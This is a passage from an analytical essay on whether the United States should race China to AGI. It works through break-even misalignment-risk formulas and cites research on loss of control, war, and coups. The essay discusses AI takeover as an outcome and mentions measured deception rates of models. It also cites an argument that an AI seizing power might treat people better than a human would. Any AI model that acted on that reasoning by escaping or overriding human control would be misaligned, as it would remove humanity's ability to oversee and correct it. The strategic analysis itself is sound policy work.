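which is 49% in the example and approaches half as D grows. On the common scale, sharing raises v, and at an equal split v is 1. However, this works only if the follower believes in advance that the winner will pay. A winner with a decisive advantage could refuse, which is a serious weakness in a remedy meant for winner-takes-all races.

### How the size of the catastrophe comes back

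Tan's result depends on four assumptions: both sides run the same risk, the loser gets almost nothing, the rival deploys regardless of what the state does, and waiting does not make deployment safer.

Tan himself drops the assumption of equal risks, but only for a state that considers itself the safer one. Such a state gains what he calls a "saviour premium" from going first, equal to D times the difference in risk. If its own risk is 20% and the rival's is 30%, the premium in the example is 9, which raises the advantage of leading from 7 to 16. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Musk and Altman. If both sides think they are the careful one, at least one of them is wrong, and Tan warns that the reasoning makes those who worry most about a catastrophe race fastest.

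The same term counts against racing if the state that hurries is the more dangerous one. If the state in the example has a 20% risk, it should let the rival go first when the rival's risk is below about 12%. If D is 900, it should do so even when the rival's risk is 19%. When the catastrophe is bad enough, a small difference in risk decides the choice, and the case for racing then depends on evidence about which side would be safer.

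Increasing the loser's share matters less unless the share is close to half. In the example, the break-even risk is 90% if the loser gets nothing, 80% if it gets a quarter of the prize, 50% if it gets 40%, and 0 if it gets 45%. Tan describes defeat as a loss of sovereignty, but in his formulas a safe defeat with S = 0 is worth 0, the same as if nobody had built AGI. If a safe defeat were worth −10 to the loser instead, the break-even risk would rise from 90% to 95%.

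The assumption that the rival will deploy regardless has much more influence. Let b again be the probability that it does. If the rival also holds back, a state that waits gets 0, and with S = 0 the break-even risk becomes

p* = (prize − I) / (prize + (1 − b)·D).

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Break-even risk, D = 10 | Break-even risk, D = 90 | Break-even risk, D = 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
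| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 82% | 47% | 9% |
| 50% | 60% | 16% | 2% |
| 0% | 45% | 9% | 1% |

The top row is Tan's result, in which D has no effect. If there is a 10% chance that the rival would hold back, a state that expects a loss of 90 should stop at a 47% risk instead of 90%, and one that expects a loss of 900 should stop at 9%.

This also weakens Tan's claim about warning shots, meaning accidents serious enough to frighten governments but not to destroy them. Tan doubts that such an accident would bring states together, as many people hope, because governments would raise their estimate of D, which cancels out, and a government that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's would speed up. He allows for an exception if the accident were bad enough to make regulators impose liability or prize sharing. The revision also cites a 2025 paper by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner,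 which finds that a larger threat makes people more impatient, so they do less to prevent it.

But an accident may also change what each government believes about the other. If Washington concludes from it that Beijing is frightened too, b falls, and in the table a small fall in b has a large effect. A higher estimate of D then makes stopping more attractive. Tan's prediction holds only if the accident leaves each side certain that the other will carry on.

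The assumption that waiting buys no safety contradicts Tan's own equations, in which the risk of misalignment shrinks with every year of safety research. His model is based on the theory of waiting, but it does not calculate the value of waiting. Its main comparison is between leading and following at the same moment, which leaves out any extra years of research. In the revision, Tan acknowledges that the changing value of AGI does not drive the result, and he leaves the best time to deploy for later work.

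As a rough calculation, suppose that each year of research removes a fifth of the remaining risk, and that the rival takes longer once nobody is chasing it. A delay of about two years and three months would cut the rival's risk from 20% to 12%, making following as good as leading. If D is 900, a delay of two months is enough. If the rival would deploy immediately, there is no delay in which to reduce the risk.

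### Before the race and during it

Abraham and colleagues found that a large enough shared loss can keep both countries careful, which seems to contradict Tan. In his revision, Tan attributes the difference to timing. He says their RAND model describes the choice countries face before a race starts, while his own describes a race already under way.

The best response to a racing rival is the same in each model, because the shared cost also cancels in the RAND payoffs once the rival accelerates. The argument therefore depends on whether a country in a race has to believe that its rival will keep racing.

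In RAND's repeated version, each round starts from the same position however fast the countries went before. If an agreement to be careful was stable in the first round, it is still stable in the tenth, provided that each side believes the other will keep it. After nine rounds of racing, they have less reason to believe this, but that obstacle is separate from the cancellation.

A race already under way supports Tan in one respect, because much of the money has been spent and a state should ignore any it cannot recover. If only a tenth of the investment in the example remains to be paid, the break-even risk rises from 90% to 99%. Hunter Ash made the broader claim that there is "no pause button".

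But Tan's discussion of verification undermines the distinction. He writes that if monitoring proved the rival was still far from deploying, a state could "step off the ledge" and put safety first, even inside the suicide region. A race would still be under way. His payoffs describe the "end-game", the revision's term for the point when one side is about to deploy. The cancellation is convincing for a government that expects its rival to deploy next month, but much weaker for one that thinks its rival is three years away, because both sides still have time to change speed. That time may also be why cooperation became possible in Root's model once it included risks that build up gradually.

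Verification could do harm near the end of the race, because a trailing state that sees its rival about to deploy may launch an unfinished system of its own. For this reason, Tan wants to combine monitoring with prize sharing.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Tan, but some general arguments against racing apply to his assumptions. In *Against Racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner gains for itself and neglect the alternatives. Tan's argument already allows for high risks. A smaller private gain would lower the break-even risk in his model, and a third option besides leading and following would change the comparison.

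The participants in the forum exchange disagreed about what such an alternative could be. One suggested that the United States could try to prevent China from building the system without building it itself. The reply was that, apart from international coordination, little short of nuclear war would stop China. Another participant thought that the United States should first create a national commission with the power to ban dangerous training runs, because otherwise China could reasonably ask why a country that does not restrain itself wants others to do so. In Tan's model, such a commission would be worthwhile if it lowered b even slightly.

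In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that a race would therefore raise the risks of war between great powers, of losing control, and of undermining liberal democracy. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. If racing makes war more likely than following does, the added danger works like Tan's private liability, because a state can avoid it by not racing. In the example, racing would no longer be worthwhile if it added about an 8% chance of a war as bad as losing control.

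Aschenbrenner mostly follows causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes and treats the rival's choice as independent of one's own. *The Leopold Model*, a commentary on his essays, objects that this reasoning makes much possible cooperation look like inevitable conflict, and that people who use it don't ask whether their reasoning causes the race. A government that expects its rival to reason as it does should treat its own decision to stop as evidence that the rival will stop too. Washington and Beijing have different information and different politics, so this evidence may be weak. But in the example with D = 90, even a 10% chance that the rival would stop too would cut the break-even risk almost in half.

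## What the winner of a race would gain

The thresholds so far have mostly assigned a safe victory a value of 1. But a state whose system does what its makers intended could still gain little if it had to fight a war on the way or if a few people used the system to take over the country. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the case for racing should expect these dangers.

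Like supporters of racing, they assume that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They reason that such an advantage would have to arrive suddenly, because rivals could match a gradual one or attack before it grew too large. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence.

### War, loss of control and power at home

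If an American system could disable China's nuclear forces, China would have a reason to attack the project before the system was finished. It might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, betting that Washington would not start a full nuclear war over an attack on data centres. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid this danger and find a problem with each. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide the project, but its data centres, power use and supply chains would probably reveal it. China might hold off because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety. Spying doesn't remove the danger either, because China could keep pace if it stole the system but would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

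*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* presents a government attack as less certain. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might not end the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A race could also cause a war that nobody planned. Governments can count missiles but not AI capabilities, so both sides might think they would win, and automated weapons would leave them less time to decide.

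Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that it is more likely if supporters of racing are right about the prize. A system able to defeat every army and every other AI would probably have improved very fast, leaving little time to work out how to control it. For both their own risk and the rival's, someone who believes in a decisive advantage should therefore use an estimate for a world in which AI improves explosively, which is probably higher than their average estimate.

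The last danger is that a system able to overpower China would also make a coup in the United States much easier. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, could overpower everyone else in the country. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but an AI that simply obeys its operators would not, so it would need principles that override their instructions. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a project built quickly and in secret would get those principles right.

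### The effect on the break-even risk

Katzke and Futerman put no probability on any of these dangers, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose that a race brings a 10% chance of war, and that a controlled system brings a 20% chance that someone seizes power at home. If both outcomes are as bad as losing control, a controlled system is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 instead of 1. Call this value g. Racing is then worth g·(1 − p), and if the rival is certain to build, the break-even risk is

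p* = 1 − v·(1 − r) / g.

With v = 0.8 and r = 15%, the break-even risk falls from 32% to 6%. With v = 0.2, it falls only from 83% to 76%. The dangers of winning therefore lower the break-even risk much more for people who could tolerate a Chinese victory than for people who dread one.

For a mutual pause, the formula becomes 1 − n/g. With n = 0.9, the result is below zero, so a state should keep the pause even if its system were certain to stay under control.

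An example in *The Manhattan Trap* shows that a small added risk can reverse a decision to build. The United States believes it has a 90% chance of controlling the system it builds. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, and it considers a Chinese system as bad as extinction whether or not China controls it. A state that cares only about survival would build, since building gives it a 90% chance of avoiding these outcomes and not building gives it 80%. But if war or a seizure of power would ruin the outcome in more than about 11% of the cases where it controls its system, it should not build.

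The drop from 32% to 6% is probably too large, because it comes from valuing an American dictatorship at 0 and a Chinese victory at 0.8. Someone who thinks the world could do fairly well under Beijing has no obvious reason to think that a dictator in Washington would be as bad as extinction. The last column of the table gives both the same value.

| Value of the rival's safe victory (v) | No war or seizure | War and seizure both worth 0 | War worth 0, seizure worth v |
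|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 32% | 6% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 41% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 76% | 78% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The risk of war might also exist without a race. If the United States stepped back and China kept building, the United States would have the same reason to attack China's project that China would have had to attack the American one. If the chance of war is 10% with or without a race, it cancels out, and the 21% in the top row becomes 29%.

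The formula depends only on the ratio of v to g, so a danger that reduces the value of both sides' victories in the same proportion doesn't affect the choice between racing and ceding. *Against Racing to AGI* lists several dangers of this kind, which would remain even if the winner's system did what its makers wanted. Criminals or fanatics might get hold of it, a series of disruptions might bring society down, or people might gradually hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they lost control without any system disobeying. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one of these dangers would ruin the victory, whoever wins. The break-even risk for ceding stays at 32%, but the threshold for a mutual pause falls from 10% to 5%, because a mutual pause avoids these dangers.

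How bad a seizure of power looks also depends on who is deciding. A president who expects to control the system himself may not see concentrated power as a drawback at all. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive, but a state can survive under a dictator. This part of their argument would therefore persuade citizens and legislators more than the people running the race.

### Whether speed could prevent a war

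Sarah Kreps argues that going faster could instead make war less likely, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by security scholars that RAND published. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when each government is unsure what the other has and what it would do. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and had one crisis after another. A shorter period of uncertainty would leave less time for mistakes. Once AGI exists, it might also help governments predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or a military exercise.

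Suppose uncertainty causes a 1% chance of war each year. The total chance is 18% over 20 years and 10% over 10 years, so halving the wait would prevent almost half the risk. But if racing doubled the yearly risk, the total over 10 years would also be 18%, and the benefit would disappear.

Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, and that governments can follow each other's progress through published tests and the amount of computing power in use. If AGI is only three years away, faster development can't bring it much sooner. The assumption that governments can follow each other's progress is harder to square with a race, since a state trying to win has good reason to hide its progress. Kreps accepts that an open state could lose out to a secretive rival, but she wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure instead of a secret weapon. Her argument therefore supports fast, open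 development more than an attempt to win.

Another contributor, Miles Brundage, considers speed itself the danger. He notes that AI companies used to hold back some finished models for months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers only days or weeks. If speed reduces the chance of war from 10% to 5%, moving faster is worthwhile only if it adds less than about five percentage points to a 10% risk of losing control.

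### Whether victory would be decisive

*Against Racing to AGI* questions whether the winner of a race would gain a decisive advantage. This may depend on the size of the lead, so that a state could dominate a rival fifteen steps behind but not one step behind. Catching up may also be easier than leading, since a rival can train its models on the leader's answers or steal the leader's system. The paper rates AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can stop the most capable state attackers. A rival falling behind could also sabotage the leader's data centres. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, might open a large gap anyway, but it would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the result. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that these points are not conclusive.

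Nuclear weapons would be the hardest obstacle to the winner's military dominance. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner claims that a superintelligent military could destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they were used. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, and millions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage them. James Fearon, who wrote another paper in the RAND collection, thinks this is very unlikely because the attacker could never test the whole operation, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off any network. If Fearon is right, even a state with a huge lead could not safely invade a nuclear power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that people guessing what a superintelligence could do may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them.

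If AGI does not give the winner of a race a decisive advantage, winning is worth less and losing does less harm. The payoff table in *Against Racing to AGI* reflects only the first effect. It gives a state that races alone 4 points if AGI is decisive and lowers this to 3 because it may not be. The state left behind gets 0 in both cases, although a footnote says that without a decisive advantage defeat "loses much of its anticipated horror". The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes. But each side gets 1 point when both race, so if the state left behind got more than 1, holding back would be the better response even to a racing rival, and the omission therefore weakens the paper's own case.

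To estimate the size of the correction on the common scale, suppose that if the lead is not decisive, the world is about as good as today's, worth 0.9, whoever is ahead. Suppose also that the rival is certain to build if the state steps back, and has a 15% risk of losing control.

| Chance that the winner's lead is decisive | Break-even risk, v = 0.8 | Break-even risk, v = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32% | 83% |
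| 50% | 24% | 51% |
| 20% | 19% | 30% |
| 0% | 15% | 15% |

Almost all of the drop in break-even risk comes from making defeat less bad. With v = 0.2 and even odds that the lead is decisive, lowering only the value of winning reduces the break-even risk from 83% to 82%. Making defeat less bad as well reduces it to 51%. So whether Fearon is right matters a great deal for someone who dreads a Chinese victory.

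Fearon's view also weakens the argument about war, because China has less reason to attack a project that could not disarm it. Someone who accepts his view can't also count the full risk of war described in *The Manhattan Trap*. However, Karl Mueller argues in the same RAND collection that governments act on what they believe a technology can do. If leaders wrongly expected a decisive advantage, the race would still carry the risk of war, but the winner would not gain that advantage.

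*Against Racing to AGI* does not say whether a state should race if its rival certainly will, because it treats that case as unrealistic. It argued in 2025 that no real race was under way, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and companies were giving many of them away. A year later, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still found no clear sign that China was racing, and noted that the United States had repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips. If this is right, an American race could raise b, the probability that China builds, and so create the danger it was meant to prevent.

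### What a lead is for

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern imagines that the United States gets AGI a year or two before China. This shows everyone that AGI is possible, so China starts a crash programme, and the United States has a year to act. It could try to cripple China's programme by hacking, ask the United Nations to approve air strikes, share the technology, or do nothing and enjoy a year of very fast growth. Gwern complains that supporters of racing never say which of these they would choose, or why a real government would go through with it. Planning to ask the AGI for a solution would not help if the government would refuse to do anything it suggested.

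Gwern bases the claim of a short lead partly on the physicist Steve Hsu's impressions of China. A commenter on *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower* checked the transcript and found Gwern's paraphrase of Hsu somewhat loose. Hsu had reported "quiet confidence" among Chinese scientists and investors that American restrictions would not stop them. These scientists and investors have reasons to sound confident, so this is weak evidence about how quickly China could catch up.

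If the winner does nothing with its lead, racing is worse than the last row of the table suggests, because the table assumed that only the winner builds. In Gwern's story the loser also builds, a year later, and could lose control of its own system. The world then faces the Chinese risk either way, and racing adds the American risk before it. If a world in which nobody loses control is worth 0.9 in both cases, the break-even risk is zero. The winner could raise it by sharing its safety methods with its rival, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If this reduced China's risk from 15% to 10%, the break-even risk would be about 6%.

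Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, considers the same period and doubts that the United States would use its lead. It did not attack Moscow in the 1950s to protect its nuclear advantage, or North Korea in the early 2000s. Hacking would be less drastic, but Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, took years to prepare against a much weaker opponent. The chance that a lead is decisive is the chance that it is large enough multiplied by the chance that the government is willing to use it. If these are 60% and one in three, the product is 20%, which corresponds to the 20% row of the table.

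A smaller lead may still be worth having. Mateusz quotes Amodei, who proposes that a coalition of democracies seek a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one". The coalition would restrict its adversaries' supply of chips, build a superior military, and offer the benefits of AI to any country that joined. It could succeed without conquest by making joining more attractive than competing. Suppose such a lead makes the future worth 0.95 instead of 0.9, and a Chinese lead makes it worth 0.85. If China still builds a year later at its original 15% risk, the break-even risk is about 11%.

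What the winner gains depends heavily on how long its lead lasts, and words like "temporary" can cover very different lengths of time. A commenter on *National Security Is Not International Security* pointed out that a lead equal to centuries of ordinary progress is very different from one of a few months. The 0.95 figure is reasonable for a coalition that has time to sign up other countries, but generous for one that has a year.

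A winner could also spend part of its lead on safety, as Aschenbrenner hopes. This would lower p without changing the break-even risk, but only if the government in charge wants to slow down while it is ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that the Trump administration would, since the administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern for alignment.

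## How bad a rival's victory would be

The value of a rival's safe victory, v, is probably the hardest number to choose in the break-even formula. If China is certain to build and has a 15% misalignment risk, lowering v from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the break-even risk from about 24% to 92%.

The people who most want America to win rarely give a value for v. Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* quotes several of them. The investor Marc Andreessen fears that "the much darker Chinese vision" could displace the American way of life, and Sam Altman warns of authoritarian states that use AI to "cement and expand their power". These statements imply that v is below 1, but not whether it is closer to 0.8 or 0.2. Some advocates also have money at stake. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, attended Donald Trump's inauguration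 and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War".

### From nearly as good to worse than extinction

niplav's simulation put a safe Chinese victory at 0.84 to 0.89 on the common scale, partly because ordinary life in China seemed tolerable. Readers can try the trade-off behind this judgement for themselves. niplav would not give up 10% of their lifespan to avoid a life like that of an average citizen in China. Someone who would give up exactly 10% values a year in China at 0.9 of a year elsewhere.

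This test is based on an average citizen, and niplav sets aside the persecution of the Uyghurs, which niplav calls a genocide, as a separate calculation. An average barely reflects severe harm to a small group. If 99% of people had lives worth 0.9 and 1% had lives worth −2, the average would still be 0.87. Anyone who gives a government's treatment of its worst-off subjects more weight than their share of the population will choose a lower v than niplav.

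To question whether the winner's nationality would matter in the long run, niplav quotes another writer, who asks whether a visitor to Europe today would notice if Carthage had beaten Rome. But niplav allows one exception. The winner would matter a great deal if a really good future requires skill at philosophy and liberal societies have much more of it.

OscarD (2025), in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, makes nearly that argument about the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). He expects people in such a future to live fairly well on average. A superintelligence could plan an economy centrally without disasters like the Great Leap Forward, and a government that nobody could overthrow might have less reason to police what people say. But he thinks this future would miss most of its possible value. He thinks the best futures require moral progress, such as extending concern to peasants,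 women, ethnic minorities and animals, and that most of this progress came from the West. If the future contains huge numbers of animals or conscious computer programs, it matters greatly whether the people in charge care about them. He points to Taiwan, which has a Chinese cultural heritage and does much better on liberalism and pluralism, as a sign that the problem is the system of government and not the culture.

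OscarD gives no number. If a Chinese victory kept 30% of the value of an American one, the break-even risk would be about 75%.

In a comment on the post, the computer engineer Wei Dai said he was torn and might slightly prefer a future dominated by the CCP, despite his family's history with it. He pointed out that the West has more people who believe that some behaviour and even some thoughts deserve eternal punishment, which a superintelligence could inflict. He also doubted that Western pluralism would survive, because it might be most efficient for copies of a single AI to run the whole economy.

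David Althaus, another commenter, had survey evidence on the first point. His team asked people in several countries whether they would create a system that made deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. About 16% to 19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed such statements, compared with about 10% to 14% of Americans. This is weak evidence against Wei Dai's argument. The analysis excluded participants who failed attention checks or answered inconsistently, which left only 1,084 of 2,980, and Wei Dai suspected that the remaining Chinese answers were still less careful than the American ones. The respondents were also ordinary people, who would probably not decide what a superintelligence does.

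Some people put v at 0. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, discusses a regime that rules the whole world and never ends. The philosopher Toby Ord classes this as an existential catastrophe. Humanity would survive but lose its chance of a good future, so the result "could be as bad as (or possibly even worse than) outright extinction". For someone who agrees, no risk of misalignment short of certainty justifies ceding the race to a rival that is sure to build.

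Many people made a similar judgement during the Cold War. According to Time, Gallup asked Britons during the Berlin crisis whether they would rather be "Red than dead", and 31% chose Red, 21% chose nuclear war, and 48% refused to answer. In the United States, a 1961 poll found that 82% preferred nuclear war to communism, according to *Better Dead Than Red*, an online exhibition page on civil defence. If a nuclear war stands in for losing control, then most Americans had a v below 0 and most Britons who answered had a v above 0, although both were judging the same Soviet Union. Some of the difference may come from how the questions were worded, or from the fact that only 3% of Britons thought they had a good chance of surviving such a war.

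The value of v also depends on how bad it is to lose control, because loss of control is the bottom of the scale. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, suggests that an AI that seized power might treat people better than a human who did. He argues that humans fall far short of their own moral standards, while current models are nicer, more patient and more honest. He calls this a rough research note. For example, suppose extinction is worth 0, an American victory 1 and a Chinese victory 0.5. If losing control always means extinction, v is 0.5 and the break-even risk is 58%. If losing control is worth 0.3 on average because the AI might be kind, v falls to (0.5 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or 0.29, and the break-even risk rises to 76%, even though a Chinese victory is still worth 0.5.

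### A higher risk and a worse future

People who say that a Chinese victory would be worse may mean either that China is more likely to lose control of its system or that it would do worse things with a system it controlled. The formula accounts for the first with r, the rival's risk of losing control, and for the second with v.

In October 2025, commenters on an online forum disagreed about which of these two concerns people have in mind. One thought that most people worry about a less valuable future. Another had seen the same person give different reasons at different times, and suspected that people choose the reason their listener will find most convincing. A third estimated that perhaps two fifths of the harm comes from a higher risk of AI takeover and three fifths from a worse future if there is no takeover.

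This estimate fits the common scale neatly. A state that wins is worth 1 − p, and a rival that builds is worth v·(1 − r). The difference splits into two parts:

(1 − p) − v·(1 − r) = (r − p) + (1 − r)·(1 − v).

The first term on the right is the harm from the extra risk, and the second is the harm from a worse future. If the American risk is 10% and the Chinese risk is 20%, the first term is 0.10. If that is two fifths of the total harm, the second term is 0.15 and v is about 0.81. A Chinese project is then worth 0.81 × 0.80 = 0.65, compared with 0.90 for an American one. The American project would be worth only 0.65 if its risk were 1 − 0.65 = 35%, which is the break-even risk.

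Double counting occurs when someone rates a Chinese victory at 0.65, all things considered, and uses that number as v. The rating already includes the chance that China loses control of its system. If they then also enter a 20% risk of that happening, the formula gives 1 − 0.65 × 0.80, or 48%, and they would accept 13 points too much risk. To avoid this, a person should set v to the value of a Chinese victory in which China's system does exactly what its makers intended.

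The commenter who gave the two-fifths figure also noted that if China wins, the race was probably close, so some of the extra takeover risk comes from the race and not from China. That part disappears if the United States steps back. If China's risk is 20% after a race but 15% without one, as in niplav's inputs, the extra risk makes up only about a quarter of the harm, and the break-even risk falls from 35% to 31%.

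Another participant wanted America to lead mainly because a lead would give more time to work on safety. This reason concerns p rather than how the Chinese government would behave.

### Whether China would be more careful

Much of the debate about whether a Chinese victory would be worse is about r. In June 2026 a writer from a country allied with the United States argued in an essay that China will not win the race, but that it would not be much worse if it did. The writer had assumed the opposite until hearing Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese politics, on a podcast. A party that cares above all about keeping power has a strong reason to fear a machine that could take it away. So the more one thinks the CCP cares about power, the more one should expect it to stop a system that nobody controls.

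The essay compares the two countries on five questions, one of which is whether they would slow down. It notes that China has refused to buy Nvidia's H200 chips although Washington lifted its ban, and that the Chinese government has publicised court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI. A country that was behind and wanted only to win would do neither. The essay concedes that Beijing may instead be building up its own chip industry because it expects a long race. A government that doesn't expect superintelligence soon has no special reason to be careful with it, so this is weak evidence that China would slow down.

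According to the essay, close supervision of companies would help China's government act before a system escaped, and openness would help America's. An American employee who sees something alarming can tell the public, while a Chinese one has to tell the right official and hope he listens. The writer cites Chernobyl and expects that many officials would rather hide a problem than be known as troublemakers.

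The third question is which country builds its models more responsibly. The writer has not yet found any sign that training Chinese models to repeat official stories makes them better liars, as some people fear. In one comparison of open models, the Chinese model GLM-5 had a deception rate of 14.5%, while two OpenAI models had rates of 47% and 59%. But the writer agrees that Chinese companies put less time into safety.

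Commenters on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a 2025 forum discussion, pressed this last point harder. One asked where to find Chinese equivalents of the research groups that test American models for danger, and whether any Chinese company had published a safety plan as detailed as OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Another cited a 2024 Concordia AI report in reply, which shows that people in China do discuss AI safety, sometimes including the risk of extinction, though this discussion is much less prominent.

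Direct evidence of what Chinese leaders think is scarce. A commenter on OscarD's post recalled the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton telling the television host Jon Stewart about a private conversation with a member of the Politburo, the small group at the top of the CCP. Hinton found him very serious about AI takeover and thought China more likely than the United States to do something about it. This is a secondhand account of one conversation. OscarD expects a Chinese lead to increase the risk, because fewer people there grasp the problem and because China's lead would be narrow, with both sides racing recklessly. The second reason does not apply if the United States has stepped back from the race.

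How much this matters depends on v, because a lower risk for China benefits only someone who wants China to succeed.

| China's risk of losing control (r) | Break-even risk, v = 0.8 | Break-even risk, v = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 81% |
| 15% | 32% | 83% |
| 40% | 52% | 88% |

A person who dreads a Chinese victory will therefore hardly change their mind after learning that China is careful. But the same evidence also bears on b, the probability that China builds if the United States stops, because leaders who are afraid of losing power to a machine should find a mutual pause attractive. At v = 0.2, a 50% chance that China would also stop cuts the break-even risk almost in half. So the essay's best argument supports a treaty more than it supports being relaxed about China winning.

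The other two questions are about v. One is how each government uses AI, and the writer thinks the American record, which includes military use and hacking, is no better than the Chinese one. The other is who would share the wealth. The writer expects an oligarchy in either case and thinks the American one might be preferable in some ways. The writer ends up "much more ambivalent" about who should win, and more worried about the race itself. If Chinese companies stay near the front mainly by training on the output of American models, then American progress also speeds up the rival that America is trying to outpace.

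### Whose good is counted

The person who started the 2025 discussion was neither American nor Chinese, and asked why they should expect an American AGI to treat them better than a Chinese one. This is the relevant question for most people, since about 4% of the world's population lives in the United States and 17% in China, leaving nearly four fifths elsewhere.

To illustrate how much this changes v, suppose an American victory is worth 1 to Americans, 0.7 to people in China and 0.8 to everyone else, while a Chinese victory is worth 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6 to the same groups. A government that counts only Americans has a v of 0.3 and a break-even risk of about 75%. For the world as a whole, an American victory is worth 0.79 on average and a Chinese one 0.64, which gives a v of 0.81 and a break-even risk of 31%. An American victory is better in both calculations, but it justifies much more danger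 when only Americans count, and the additional danger would fall on everyone.

Participants in the discussion disagreed about how either winner would treat everyone else. One expected China to share the wealth more equally, since American wages have stagnated while the richest have pulled ahead. Another replied that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism", has been slow to help consumers during downturns, and wants young people to toughen up through hardship. This commenter thought America was more likely to change direction, because it holds elections every few years and a shock to ordinary people's incomes could quickly change its politics. A third said that Americans at least argue about how to provide for the rest of the world, while people he had met in China were confused that any country would have a policy other than putting itself first.

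If all future people count, the comparison changes again, because small differences between two decent societies matter less than the chance of an extraordinarily good one. Suppose an ordinary good future is worth 1 and the best kind is worth 100. If America has a 10% chance of reaching the best kind and China has a 5% chance, their victories are worth 10.9 and 5.95, so v is 0.55. If China's chance is only 1%, v is 0.18. So v depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two chances. OscarD and niplav both take this long view, but OscarD thinks China's chance is much lower than America's, while niplav thinks both chances are low and not very different. This explains most of their disagreement.

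### How long the regime would last

A dictatorship that lasts fifty years ruins many lives, but it takes up a tiny part of a future that could last for millions of years. For someone who counts all future people, v therefore depends mostly on whether a victorious regime would be permanent. If a temporary regime would leave the long-run future as good as an American victory would have, then

v = 1 − (chance that the regime is permanent) × (1 − value of permanent rule).

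The table gives the break-even risk when China is certain to build and has a 15% risk.

| Chance that the regime is permanent | Permanent rule worth 0.5 | Permanent rule worth 0 | Permanent rule worth −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 19% | 21% |
| 25% | 26% | 36% | 47% |
| 50% | 36% | 58% | 79% |
| 100% | 58% | 100% | none |

In the top row, even someone who considers permanent rule worse than losing control should not race at a risk much above 20%. For someone who cares only about people alive today, the bottom row applies at any chance of permanence, because those people would live under the regime for the rest of their lives whether it lasted fifty years or forever.

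The economist Bryan Caplan is one of the few people to have published a probability of lasting global totalitarianism. On Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand, though he admitted that this was guesswork. His estimate includes the chance that such a regime appears at all, from any cause, so the chance that a regime would last once it had won an AI race must be higher.

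Caplan also thinks that people who want a world government to prevent catastrophes may bring about this greater danger. That would count against a mutual pause if enforcing it required such a government. If enforcement added a 5% chance of permanent tyranny, valued at 0, a world where neither side builds would be worth 0.855 instead of 0.9, and the break-even risk for a mutual pause would rise from 10% to about 15%.

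None of the twentieth century's totalitarian states has lasted a hundred years. The Soviet Union fell after about seventy, and the governments of China and North Korea are still in power. If such a regime had a 1% chance of falling each year, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 1 in 23,000. For it to have an even chance, something would have to reduce the yearly risk to about 0.07%.

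AI might make a dictatorship permanent. Dictatorships have fallen because their soldiers refused to shoot, their economies failed, their rivals outdid them or their leaders died without a clear successor. Aschenbrenner's obedient machines would remove the first cause, and a superintelligence that plans the economy well might remove the second. A decisive advantage over every other country would remove the third. A ruler could also have an AI enforce his wishes after his death. But these advantages come from the technology and would help an American dictator just as much, so someone who expects AI to make Chinese rule permanent should expect it to do the same for a seizure of power in Washington. If the winner's advantage is not decisive, foreign competition continues and the top rows of the table are more plausible.

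### What evidence could bear on v

The most direct evidence is how China treats people it already controls. Critics in the 2025 discussion pointed to Xinjiang and Hong Kong. One of them thought the police state in Xinjiang was harsher than anything the United States has done to its own citizens. In Hong Kong, China suppressed protests by people demanding the political rights it had promised them. Both cases involve people the CCP considers its own and suspects of disloyalty.

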